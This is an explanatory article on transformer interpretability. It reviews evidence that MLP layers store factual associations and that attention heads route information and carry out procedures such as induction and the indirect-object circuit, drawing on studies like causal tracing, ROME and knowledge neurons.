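# Where language models store facts and where they carry out procedures

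## The question and the parts of a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers with the same structure. Two prompts show two different abilities. Given "The capital of France is", a model continues with "Paris". The prompt does not contain that word, so the model must have learned it in training and stored it in its weights. Given "Dovrin Kelasu, Mipto Varnesh, Dovrin", a model continues with "Kelasu". These names are invented, so the model cannot have learned in training that they go together. It needs some way to find the earlier "Dovrin" in the prompt and copy what came after it.

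A standard transformer runs every prompt through all of its layers, so in a literal sense the same weights answer both prompts. The interesting question is which weights affect which answer. This matters in practice because anyone trying to correct or delete a fact would want to know which weights to change and whether the change will harm the model's arithmetic.

### The residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Its width, d, ranges from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that analyzes very small transformers.

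Each layer has two parts that act in turn, a set of attention heads and then an MLP layer (also called the feed-forward layer). If x is the stream as the layer receives it, then, leaving out a normalisation step, the layer computes:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

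Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a vector that layer 5 adds is still there at layer 30 unless some layer in between cancels it, and any later head or neuron can read it. So a researcher who finds information in the stream at layer 30 learns little about which weights put it there. The stream is also crowded, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By Elhage and colleagues' count, the neurons that have written to the stream by the middle of a 50-layer model outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads mainly erase what earlier layers wrote, which is neither storing facts nor, in any interesting sense, running a procedure.

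### Attention heads

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each position up to and including the current one. The dot product of a key and the query measures how well they match, and positions with better matches get larger shares of attention. The shares add up to one. A value matrix extracts some of the information at each position, the head averages these values, weighted by the shares, and an output matrix writes the result into the stream at the current position.

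Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's four matrices work as two pairs. The query and key matrices determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies and in what form. The separation between the pairs causes a characteristic error. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The query and key matrices link "keep" to "in" and "at", while the value and output matrices link "keep" to "mind" and "bay", so the head cannot tie "in" to "mind" in particular.

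With the invented names, some head at the second "Dovrin" has to read from "Kelasu" and copy it. Heads that do this, which the same paper named induction heads, also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which tokens usually follow which could not help. The matrices also held associations closer to facts. In a one-layer model, a head could read from "Israel" when the current token was "K" and raise the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. This is some evidence that attention weights can store facts, but little evidence of how often they do so in ordinary models, because these small transformers had no MLP layers and so had few other places to store the association.

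### MLP layers

An MLP layer works on each position by itself and cannot read from the others. It consists of neurons, typically 4d of them. Each neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its own input vector, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero), and uses the outcome to scale its output vector. The layer's output is the sum of all these scaled vectors. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write this as:

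MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here f is the nonlinear function, the rows of K are the input vectors and the rows of V are the output vectors. "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" calls the input vectors keys and the output vectors values, because it treats the layer as a memory in which each key matches a pattern in the text and its value raises the probability of the tokens likely to follow.

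An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so attention often has to bring information from different positions together first. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a made-up circuit (a set of connected heads and neurons that produces some behaviour) for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron that responds to the mixture of the two words then raises the score of "Prize". The link to "Prize" is in the neuron's weights, but the neuron needs the head to get the right input, so even in this toy case it is slightly awkward to ask where the fact is.

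### How the parameters divide

In the standard design, each layer has four d by d attention matrices, counted over all its heads, for a total of 4d² parameters. The MLP layer has two matrices of d by 4d, for a total of 8d². The model that Geva and colleagues studied had d = 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per layer, so each layer had about 4.2 million attention parameters and 8.4 million MLP parameters. This is why people often say that MLP layers hold two thirds of a transformer's parameters.

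Newer designs change the ratio. Many now use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two input vectors and multiplies the two results, so the layer needs three matrices. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), which proposed several such layers, cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the parameter count constant, and the layers in Meta's Llama 2 still have 8d² parameters by the count in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025). Developers have often widened the layers since then. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026) gives 3.5d to 4d neurons as typical for modern gated models, or 10.5d² to 12d² parameters. Attention has shrunk in models where several heads share one set of keys and values. In the smallest model of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 32 heads share 8 sets, which reduces attention to 2.5d² parameters.

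Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In the design that *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) studies, a layer with E experts has (4 + 9E)d² parameters, but only 13d² are used for each token. The most lopsided figures here are from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The larger model has 128 experts in each layer and uses 4 per token, so about 3.6 billion of its 114.71 billion MLP parameters are active for each token.

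| Model | Attention | MLP | MLP share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design, per layer | 4d² | 8d² | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B, per layer | 2.5d² | 10.5d² | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b, all experts | 0.96 billion | 114.71 billion | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b, active for one token | 0.96 billion | about 3.6 billion | 79% |

These proportions make MLP layers the natural place to look for a large store of facts, but they are weak evidence that the facts are there. A parameter count measures capacity, which procedures can use too.

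### Facts, procedures and 7 × 8

For a language model, a fact can be defined as an association between particular items that the model has to learn individually because no rule would yield it. Knowing the capitals of Spain and Italy, for example, does not help to work out the capital of France. Factual recall means producing such an association from the weights, without a source in the prompt. A procedure, such as copying, comparing or adding, is a computation that applies to many inputs, including new ones. The natural test for a procedure is therefore how well the model performs on inputs absent from its training data, such as random tokens and invented names.

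It can be hard to tell whether a model is recalling a fact or carrying out a procedure. A model that completes "7 × 8 =" with 56 may have stored the whole line, since multiplication tables appear in a great many texts, or it may use a method that works for any two numbers. Testing it on 4,817 × 362, which hardly any text contains, would show whether it has a general method, but not whether it uses that method on 7 × 8.

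Recalling an ordinary fact also involves a procedure. To complete "The Colosseum is in the city of", a model has to select the right attribute of the landmark. Replacing "city" with "country" changes the answer from "Rome" to "Italy". Heimersheim and Nanda suggest comparing these two prompts to find the components that select the attribute. Such components would be important for factual recall but might not store any facts about the Colosseum.

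### Three senses of "where"

Someone who asks where a model keeps a fact may want to know which weights store the association and would differ if training had taught the model something else. They may instead want to know which components the model causally depends on, so that disturbing them changes the answer. Or they may want to know at which layer and token position an observer can read the fact.

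An example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish where information can be read, where the model uses it, and where it is stored. PatchLens is a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside a model. It uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, applying the lens to the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, so an observer can read the city from that vector. The tool can also test whether the model uses the information there. Copying the vector into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This does not show where the fact is stored, because any of the earlier layers could have written the information into the stream.

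The information that can be read from a layer may also differ from the information the model uses. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. Strong activity is no more reliable as a sign of use. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that a component can be highly active but causally unnecessary, for instance because a later layer cancels its output.

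The question is also ambiguous about what kind of thing has a location. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates components, the places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Anyone can point to a component, such as a head or a neuron, in the code, but a researcher has to argue for the existence of a feature, such as a direction in the residual stream that stands for "located in Paris".

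### Patching, ablation and double dissociation

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run. In the version that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that output carries information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats this for every layer. The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment detects. These two prompts have different landmarks but the same language and form, so components that only detect that the text is English don't affect the result. Using English and Italian versions of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out components that handle the language.

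The direction of the swap also matters. Putting an activation from a working run into a spoiled run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while the reverse swap tests whether the answer depends on it. The two tests give different results on the "Nobel Peace" circuit. Spoiling either word, the head's output or the neuron's output breaks the answer, so all of them are necessary. When they are restored one at a time, only the neuron's output brings back "Prize", because it already reflects everything that fed into the neuron. A researcher who ran only the restoring experiment would place the whole fact in the neuron and overlook the head. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, results can also change with the measure of success and the way the prompt is spoiled.

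Ablation is a blunter method that replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, to see what the model can no longer do. For example, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" should end in "Mary", and certain heads copy that name into place. When a researcher removes one of these heads, backup heads that do not normally do this work take over part of it. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup heads compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. Ablation can therefore make an important component look minor. It can also make an unrelated component look important, because a layer whose removal spoils the Colosseum answer may process English in general rather than information about landmarks.

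To show that two abilities depend on different parts of a model, a researcher needs a pair of results. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing some MLP neurons cuts a model's accuracy on capital cities from 90 to 20 per cent but leaves its accuracy on completing repeated patterns at 90. Recall may just be the more fragile ability, which any damage of that size would impair first. That explanation is much less plausible if removing certain attention heads cuts accuracy on patterns to 20 per cent and leaves capital cities at 90. Neuropsychologists use this test on patients with brain damage and call such a pair of results a double dissociation.

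### Four views

Philosophers describe the contrast as one between knowing-that (knowledge of a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France) and knowing-how (the ability to do something, such as add or ride a bicycle). The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing-how is not just a form of knowing-that, and some philosophers still dispute this.

The most familiar view of transformers is that MLP layers store facts while attention heads route information and run algorithms, and Zhang and colleagues describe the two parts in similar terms. Other researchers hold that heads and MLP layers each do both jobs. A third view is that facts and procedures are divided along resources, such as the number of parameters versus the number of layers, or along directions within the weights, rather than between modules. Others doubt that the distinction between knowing-that and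 knowing-how applies to a network's weights at all. If it doesn't, there may be no good answer to where each of them is.

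## The case that MLP layers store facts

The idea that MLP layers store facts starts from a formula by Geva and colleagues, MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V. Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value.

### A memory with two facts

A layer with two neurons is enough to show how this could work. Suppose that the residual stream has only four numbers. The first two record how strongly the text concerns France and Japan, and the last two raise the scores of "Paris" and "Tokyo" as the next token. The keys and values are:

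k₁ = (1, −1, 0, 0), v₁ = (0, 0, 2, 0)

k₂ = (−1, 1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0, 0, 0, 2)

The layer receives x = (3, 1, 0, 0), from a text that is mainly about France but also mentions Japan. The dot products with the two keys are:

x · k₁ = 3 − 1 = 2

x · k₂ = −3 + 1 = −2

The function f keeps the 2 and turns the −2 into zero, so the output is 2v₁ + 0v₂ = (0, 0, 4, 0). The layer adds this to the stream, which becomes (3, 1, 4, 0), and "Paris" now has a higher score than "Tokyo". The fact is easy to locate in this layer because changing only v₁ could make the model output "Lyon" as the capital of France, while the answer about Japan would stay the same.

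Real MLP layers need not work like this, because any network with two matrices and a nonlinear function between them fits the formula, including one that adds numbers. Only examining trained models can show whether they contain a store of facts.

### What the keys and values of a trained model contain

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, which contains just over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, 10 from each layer. For each key, they ran the beginnings of all the training sentences through the model and kept the 25 that activated the key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key.

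Most of these patterns were n-grams (short strings of words) or topics, not facts. N-grams were the majority up to layer 9, and topics were the majority from layer 10. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in the sixth to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the last to text about television shows. A neuron that detects text about television probably helps the model predict the next word, but it doesn't contain a belief about the world that someone could correct.

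The values matched the keys only loosely. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to each value and compared its top-ranked token with the token that came next in the text that activated the key most. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, and agreement rose to only 3.5 per cent in the layers above. Random guessing would give 0.0004 per cent, so keys and values are clearly related, but on this test more than 96 per cent of the neurons did not behave like the two in the example. The test is strict, because it uses one text per key and assumes that the unembedding can decode values from every layer.

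The layers usually combined many memories at once. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons. In every layer, the top-ranked token of the combined output didn't match that of any single value in at least about 68 per cent of cases. When a single value did match, which was the closest this model came to a simple lookup, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60 per cent of the time.

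Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, studied the values alone, using the same Wikipedia model and the 12-layer version of OpenAI's GPT-2. For each sampled value, annotators looked for themes shared by at least four of the 30 tokens it raised most. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1 per cent of the tokens fitted a theme, compared with 22.7 per cent for random vectors. The figures for GPT-2 were about 37 and 16 per cent. One GPT-2 value raised "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another raised "which", "whose" and "whom". The values also affected what the model wrote: strengthening just 10 of them made its output almost 50 per cent less toxic. This is good evidence that MLP layers store which words belong together, but a theme such as food and drink is much less specific than the association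 between France and Paris.

### Neurons for particular facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, started from the facts and searched for neurons that affected them. They used BERT-base, a Google model from 2018 that fills in a blank in a sentence. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the prompt was "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They gave each MLP neuron a score:

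Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer. In practice, Dai and colleagues raised the neuron's activation from zero to w̄ in 20 steps and added up its effect on P at each step. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that met this threshold on most of the differently worded prompts for the fact, to remove those that respond only to a certain wording.

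This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the last threshold until the average for each relation (such as "capital of") lay between two and five. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17 per cent. Setting neurons picked only for being highly active to zero lowered the probability by just 1.47 per cent.

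The chosen neurons clearly matter for the facts, but they cannot be the only place where BERT stores the facts, because about 70 per cent of the probability remained without those neurons. Some of them may not be specific to one fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared almost none, which suggests that some neurons respond to the idea of a capital and not to Ireland in particular. The search also covered only MLP neurons, so it could not have found a fact stored in an attention head.

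### Causal tracing

A fair test has to compare MLP layers with attention. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did so with a form of activation patching that they called causal tracing. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each fact they ran it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model received a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle". Meng and colleagues saved all the activations.
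2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer, so that the model usually lost the answer.
3. In the restored run, they added the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token, and let the model continue from there.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject ("Needle") in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, which was surprising because this token comes well before the model has to answer. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, though attention mattered more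 at the end of the prompt.

A further experiment tested whether the MLP layers process the subject or merely pass it along. Meng and colleagues restored the stream at a low layer but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The restored vector then lost its effect, even though it carried a clean version of the name. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead caused no similar loss. This suggests that the middle MLP layers compute something from the subject's name that the model needs for its answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers retrieve the subject's properties and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

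### Writing a new fact into one layer

If this account is right, it should be possible to change a fact by editing one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues developed a method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the layer's second matrix, W (the V of the first formula, transposed), as a memory that returns a value for each key. Here the key is the pattern of activation across all the layer's neurons when the model reads the subject, rather than the input vector of one neuron, as it was earlier.

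To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key, k*. It runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random texts, records the activations of the layer's neurons at the last token of the name, and averages them. The next step is to find a value, v*. An optimiser searches for an output vector that would make the model answer "Paris" but would barely change how it continues "The Space Needle is a". So far the weights are unchanged. The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

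Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the new matrix returns exactly the new value for this key. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and using its inverse keeps the change to other memories as small as possible.

Meng and colleagues tried 7,500 such false facts on GPT-2 XL. They checked whether the false answer became more probable than the true one, whether this also held for other wordings, and whether the model still gave true answers about similar subjects. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to another city, for instance, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

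| Method | False answer wins | False answer wins in other wordings | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After a ROME edit, the model did almost as well on similar subjects as the unedited model, while ordinary fine-tuning spoiled many of them. Editing the neurons identified by Dai and colleagues' method hardly worked, although those neurons had influenced the facts in BERT. ROME edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in a new city does not name the Space Needle when asked which landmark that city is famous for, as one would expect of a memory whose keys are subjects.

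ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the facts are stored there. Their evidence is weaker because other researchers have also changed facts by editing weights outside the places that tracing identifies. The experiments also covered only facts about named subjects, not numerical or logical knowledge, so they don't show whether the same layers also carry out procedures.

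### Three steps of recall

In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the correct next word is "Apple". At each token, the model can use only that token and the ones before it, so the MLP layers at "Music" cannot use the words "is owned by". If those layers store facts about Beats Music, they have to retrieve them without information about which one is needed.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found a process of this kind in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

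The first step is enrichment of the subject. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the stream at the subject's last token, took the 50 top-ranked tokens and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In GPT-2 XL, setting the outputs of early MLP layers to zero, ten layers at a time, cut the share by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30 per cent. The comparison clearly favours the MLP layers, but removing ten of them is crude and may also damage how the model processes the name itself.

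Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues blocked that position from reading the words outside the subject, a few layers at a time, the probability of the answer fell by up to 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking it from reading the subject lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent. The effect of blocking the subject peaked in later layers than the effect of blocking the other words, so information about the relation arrives first.

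In the last step, attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract one attribute from the enriched subject. In GPT-2 XL, the final answer was the top-ranked token in the output of at least one attention layer at that position for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for the MLP layers. This is a real selection, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. Some of these heads also had links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the MLP layers may not be the only place facts are stored.

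On this account, the MLP layers supply most of the facts, but the model needs attention to use them. The account also places the enrichment in lower layers than the middle layers that Meng and colleagues had singled out. How far it applies to newer models is uncertain. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but reports that attention matters more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen family.

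### An attempt to read the lookup table

None of these experiments explains how MLP layers turn a name into a set of facts. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. They studied a narrow case in which Pythia 2.8B, a model from 2023, had to complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

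Nanda and colleagues identified the layers a model uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. For athletes with two-token names, attention layers 0 and 1 bring the first name to the surname's position. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport, and later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The researchers could still read the sport from the surname's position after removing all attention from layer 2 onwards. Even without training a classifier, they reached 86 per cent accuracy by using the directions that one later head translates into the three sports. This is stronger evidence of location than the tracing results, because it isolates a small part of the network that performs the whole lookup.

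Nanda and colleagues were much less successful at explaining what happens inside those five layers. One hypothesis was that certain neurons detect "Michael" together with "Jordan" and directly output every fact about him. If so, the same neurons should matter for all of those facts. When they disabled neurons one at a time, they found little correlation between each neuron's effects on different facts. The layers also depend on one another, so the lookup does not happen in a single step.

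Nanda and colleagues also considered the hypothesis that the first few layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, which the later layers then look up, but they could not turn it into a full explanation. The hypothesis was partly right, since the vector for "Michael Jordan" was more than a mixture of the vectors for other Michaels and other Jordans. But if the intermediate code were arbitrary, the sport should not be readable from it, and a classifier's accuracy at reading the sport already improved during the supposed coding layers. The model also treated known and unknown names differently from an early stage.

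They concluded that there may be little to explain, because no rule links an athlete's name to a sport. Training therefore has no structure to discover, and there is no reason to expect tidy weights. They also guessed that models such as GPT-3 have learned more facts than they have neurons, which would force them to spread facts over many neurons (superposition). Their explanation is plausible, but a lookup table without readable parts is hard to distinguish from a mechanism that researchers don't yet understand. Nanda later called the results "fairly negative" but still counted the work among the studies of factual recall that he trusts most.

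### Better units than neurons

Researchers have since looked for better units of analysis than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as combinations of features, using only a few from a large set at a time. If neurons are hard to interpret because of superposition, these features should be easier.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared MLP neurons with sparse autoencoders on several models, including Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In one test, a language model wrote a description of each neuron or autoencoder feature, then used the description to predict which texts would activate it. In a middle layer of the smaller Gemma model, the autoencoder scored 0.782 and the MLP neurons 0.710. Counting only the ten most active neurons for each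 token raised the neurons' score to 0.772. However, an untrained network with random weights scored 0.679, so a fairly high score is weak evidence that training has stored anything meaningful.

A member of the team also judged 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from that layer without knowing which was which. That person saw no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. By contrast, all 160 keys in the 2020 study had a pattern, but a pattern needed to appear in only three of 25 texts to count.

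The test most relevant to facts measured whether changing a few features could alter one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without altering another, such as its continent. The other attributes usually stayed the same, but the intended one hardly ever changed. The success rate was about 1 per cent for neurons and 0.2 per cent for the autoencoder. ROME, which rewrites a layer's response to a whole pattern of activation, had succeeded almost every time. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but both results are consistent with each fact being stored across many neurons.

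### Building a store of facts by hand

Hazy Research, a group at Stanford University, has constructed MLP layers that store a chosen set of facts. The group defines a set of facts as a mapping from keys to values, for example from "France" to "Paris". A layer stores the set if, for every key, the layer's output for that key has a higher dot product with the right value than with any other. This is close to how a language model picks its next token.

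Such a layer needs a minimum number of parameters to store F facts. Choosing one answer out of F takes log₂F bits, so F independent facts take about F log₂F bits. A thousand facts need about 10,000 bits, and a million need about 20 million. Since each parameter can hold only a limited number of bits, the number of parameters has to grow at least in proportion to F log F. Earlier experiments had found that trained language models store facts at close to this rate.

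In July 2026, Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, presented a construction that reaches this rate without any training. It is a gated MLP layer whose input vectors are all random and form the matrices A and G. If vᵢ is the value that belongs to the key kᵢ, the layer is:

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

B = (1/F) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ

MLP(x) = B φ(x)

The symbol ⊙ means that the layer multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so φ(x) is the list of neuron activations. For an input q, the output works out as:

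MLP(q) = (1/F) Σᵢ vᵢ (φ(kᵢ) · φ(q))

The layer thus returns a blend of all the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys are more similar to the input. When q is one of the stored keys, its own value gets a large weight and the others get small ones, so the layer gives the right answer. This is a Hebbian memory, an old design, except that it compares the keys after the neurons have transformed them. The optimal rate holds when the keys and values are spread evenly over all directions. For less evenly spread vectors, the capacity falls by a factor that depends on their arrangement. In experiments with evenly spread vectors, the capacity was within a factor of 6 to 10 of that of MLP layers trained on the facts in the ordinary way.

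The construction may help explain why *Fact Finding* got stuck. Each neuron's input vectors are random, and its output vector (a column of B) is a weighted sum of the values of all F facts. Someone examining the neurons one at a time would find neither a meaningful key nor a meaningful value, even though the layer works as a lookup table that recalls every fact. The construction does not show that trained models use the same arrangement, and Garcia and colleagues list how pretrained models store facts as an open question.

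It is also unclear how readily a transformer would store facts in such a layer rather than elsewhere. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (November 2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had put an earlier construction into a one-layer transformer. That construction compressed each key into a code of about log F numbers, then expanded the code into the value. The transformer recalled more than 99 per cent of the facts in an artificial task, but only after several changes to its design. They removed the residual connections, because information could otherwise bypass the MLP layer. They also fixed the value and output matrices of the attention heads so that these only passed vectors on unchanged. Otherwise, the transformer could have stored the facts in its attention weights.

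With these changes, Dugan and colleagues could replace an MLP layer with one that had learned different facts. The transformer then gave the new answers without further training, and its loss on other tokens changed by less than 3 per cent. In this transformer, the facts are in the MLP layer and the routing is in attention, but only because the changes ruled out other arrangements. An ordinary language model keeps its residual connections and learns its attention matrices freely, so its design doesn't force the same division.

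## The case that attention routes information and runs algorithms

A transformer's MLP layers cannot read from other positions, so any procedure whose answer depends on several tokens has to use attention. But the heads might only move information between positions while the MLP layers do the computation, so the case that attention also runs algorithms depends on what particular heads do.

### Induction heads

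The string "Dovrin Kelasu, Mipto Varnesh, Dovrin" shows how attention can carry out a whole procedure. If each name is one token, it has the form A B … A, and the right continuation is B. One ordinary head is not enough. A query at the second "Dovrin" can easily match the first "Dovrin", but the head has to read from the position after it, where the vector at first represents only "Kelasu". Two heads in different layers solve the problem:

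1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Kelasu" reads from the position before it and adds the result to the stream. The vector at "Kelasu" now also records that "Dovrin" came just before.
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Dovrin" produces a query that matches positions preceded by "Dovrin". "Kelasu" is in such a position, so the head reads from it and raises its score as the next token.

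The same weights work for any A and B.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers during training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). To measure how much a model benefits from earlier text, they compared its loss (its average error in predicting the next token) at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, developed no induction heads and gained little from earlier text.

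The change was visible in individual predictions. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

The timing alone could mislead. As Olsson and colleagues point out, the models might have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and much else besides. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head's key at position j became a mixture:

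k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. Every key can now contain information about the previous token, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models without MLP layers, deleting the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit from earlier text.

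Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is strong evidence that induction heads are necessary for predicting such sequences, but not that they account for most of what a large model gains from ordinary text.

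### Choosing between two names

Copying is harder when the prompt contains several candidates. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to". The model scored the right name (Mary) above the other 99.3 per cent of the time. A simple rule gives the answer: find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues found that a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads carries out this rule, and divided these heads into seven classes.

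| Heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", read from the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", read from the position after the first, which also signals a repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", read from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from both Johns |
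| Name movers | At the final "to", read from "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they read from |
| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The name movers generally copy names well. When Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of various names through these heads' value and output matrices, the original name was among the five top-ranked tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

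The earlier heads transmit something more abstract, mostly the position of the first "John". To show this, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that implied a different position. This lowered the model's preference for "Mary" by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from sentences with another name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. This part of the circuit hardly depends on which names the sentence contains, as one would expect of a procedure.

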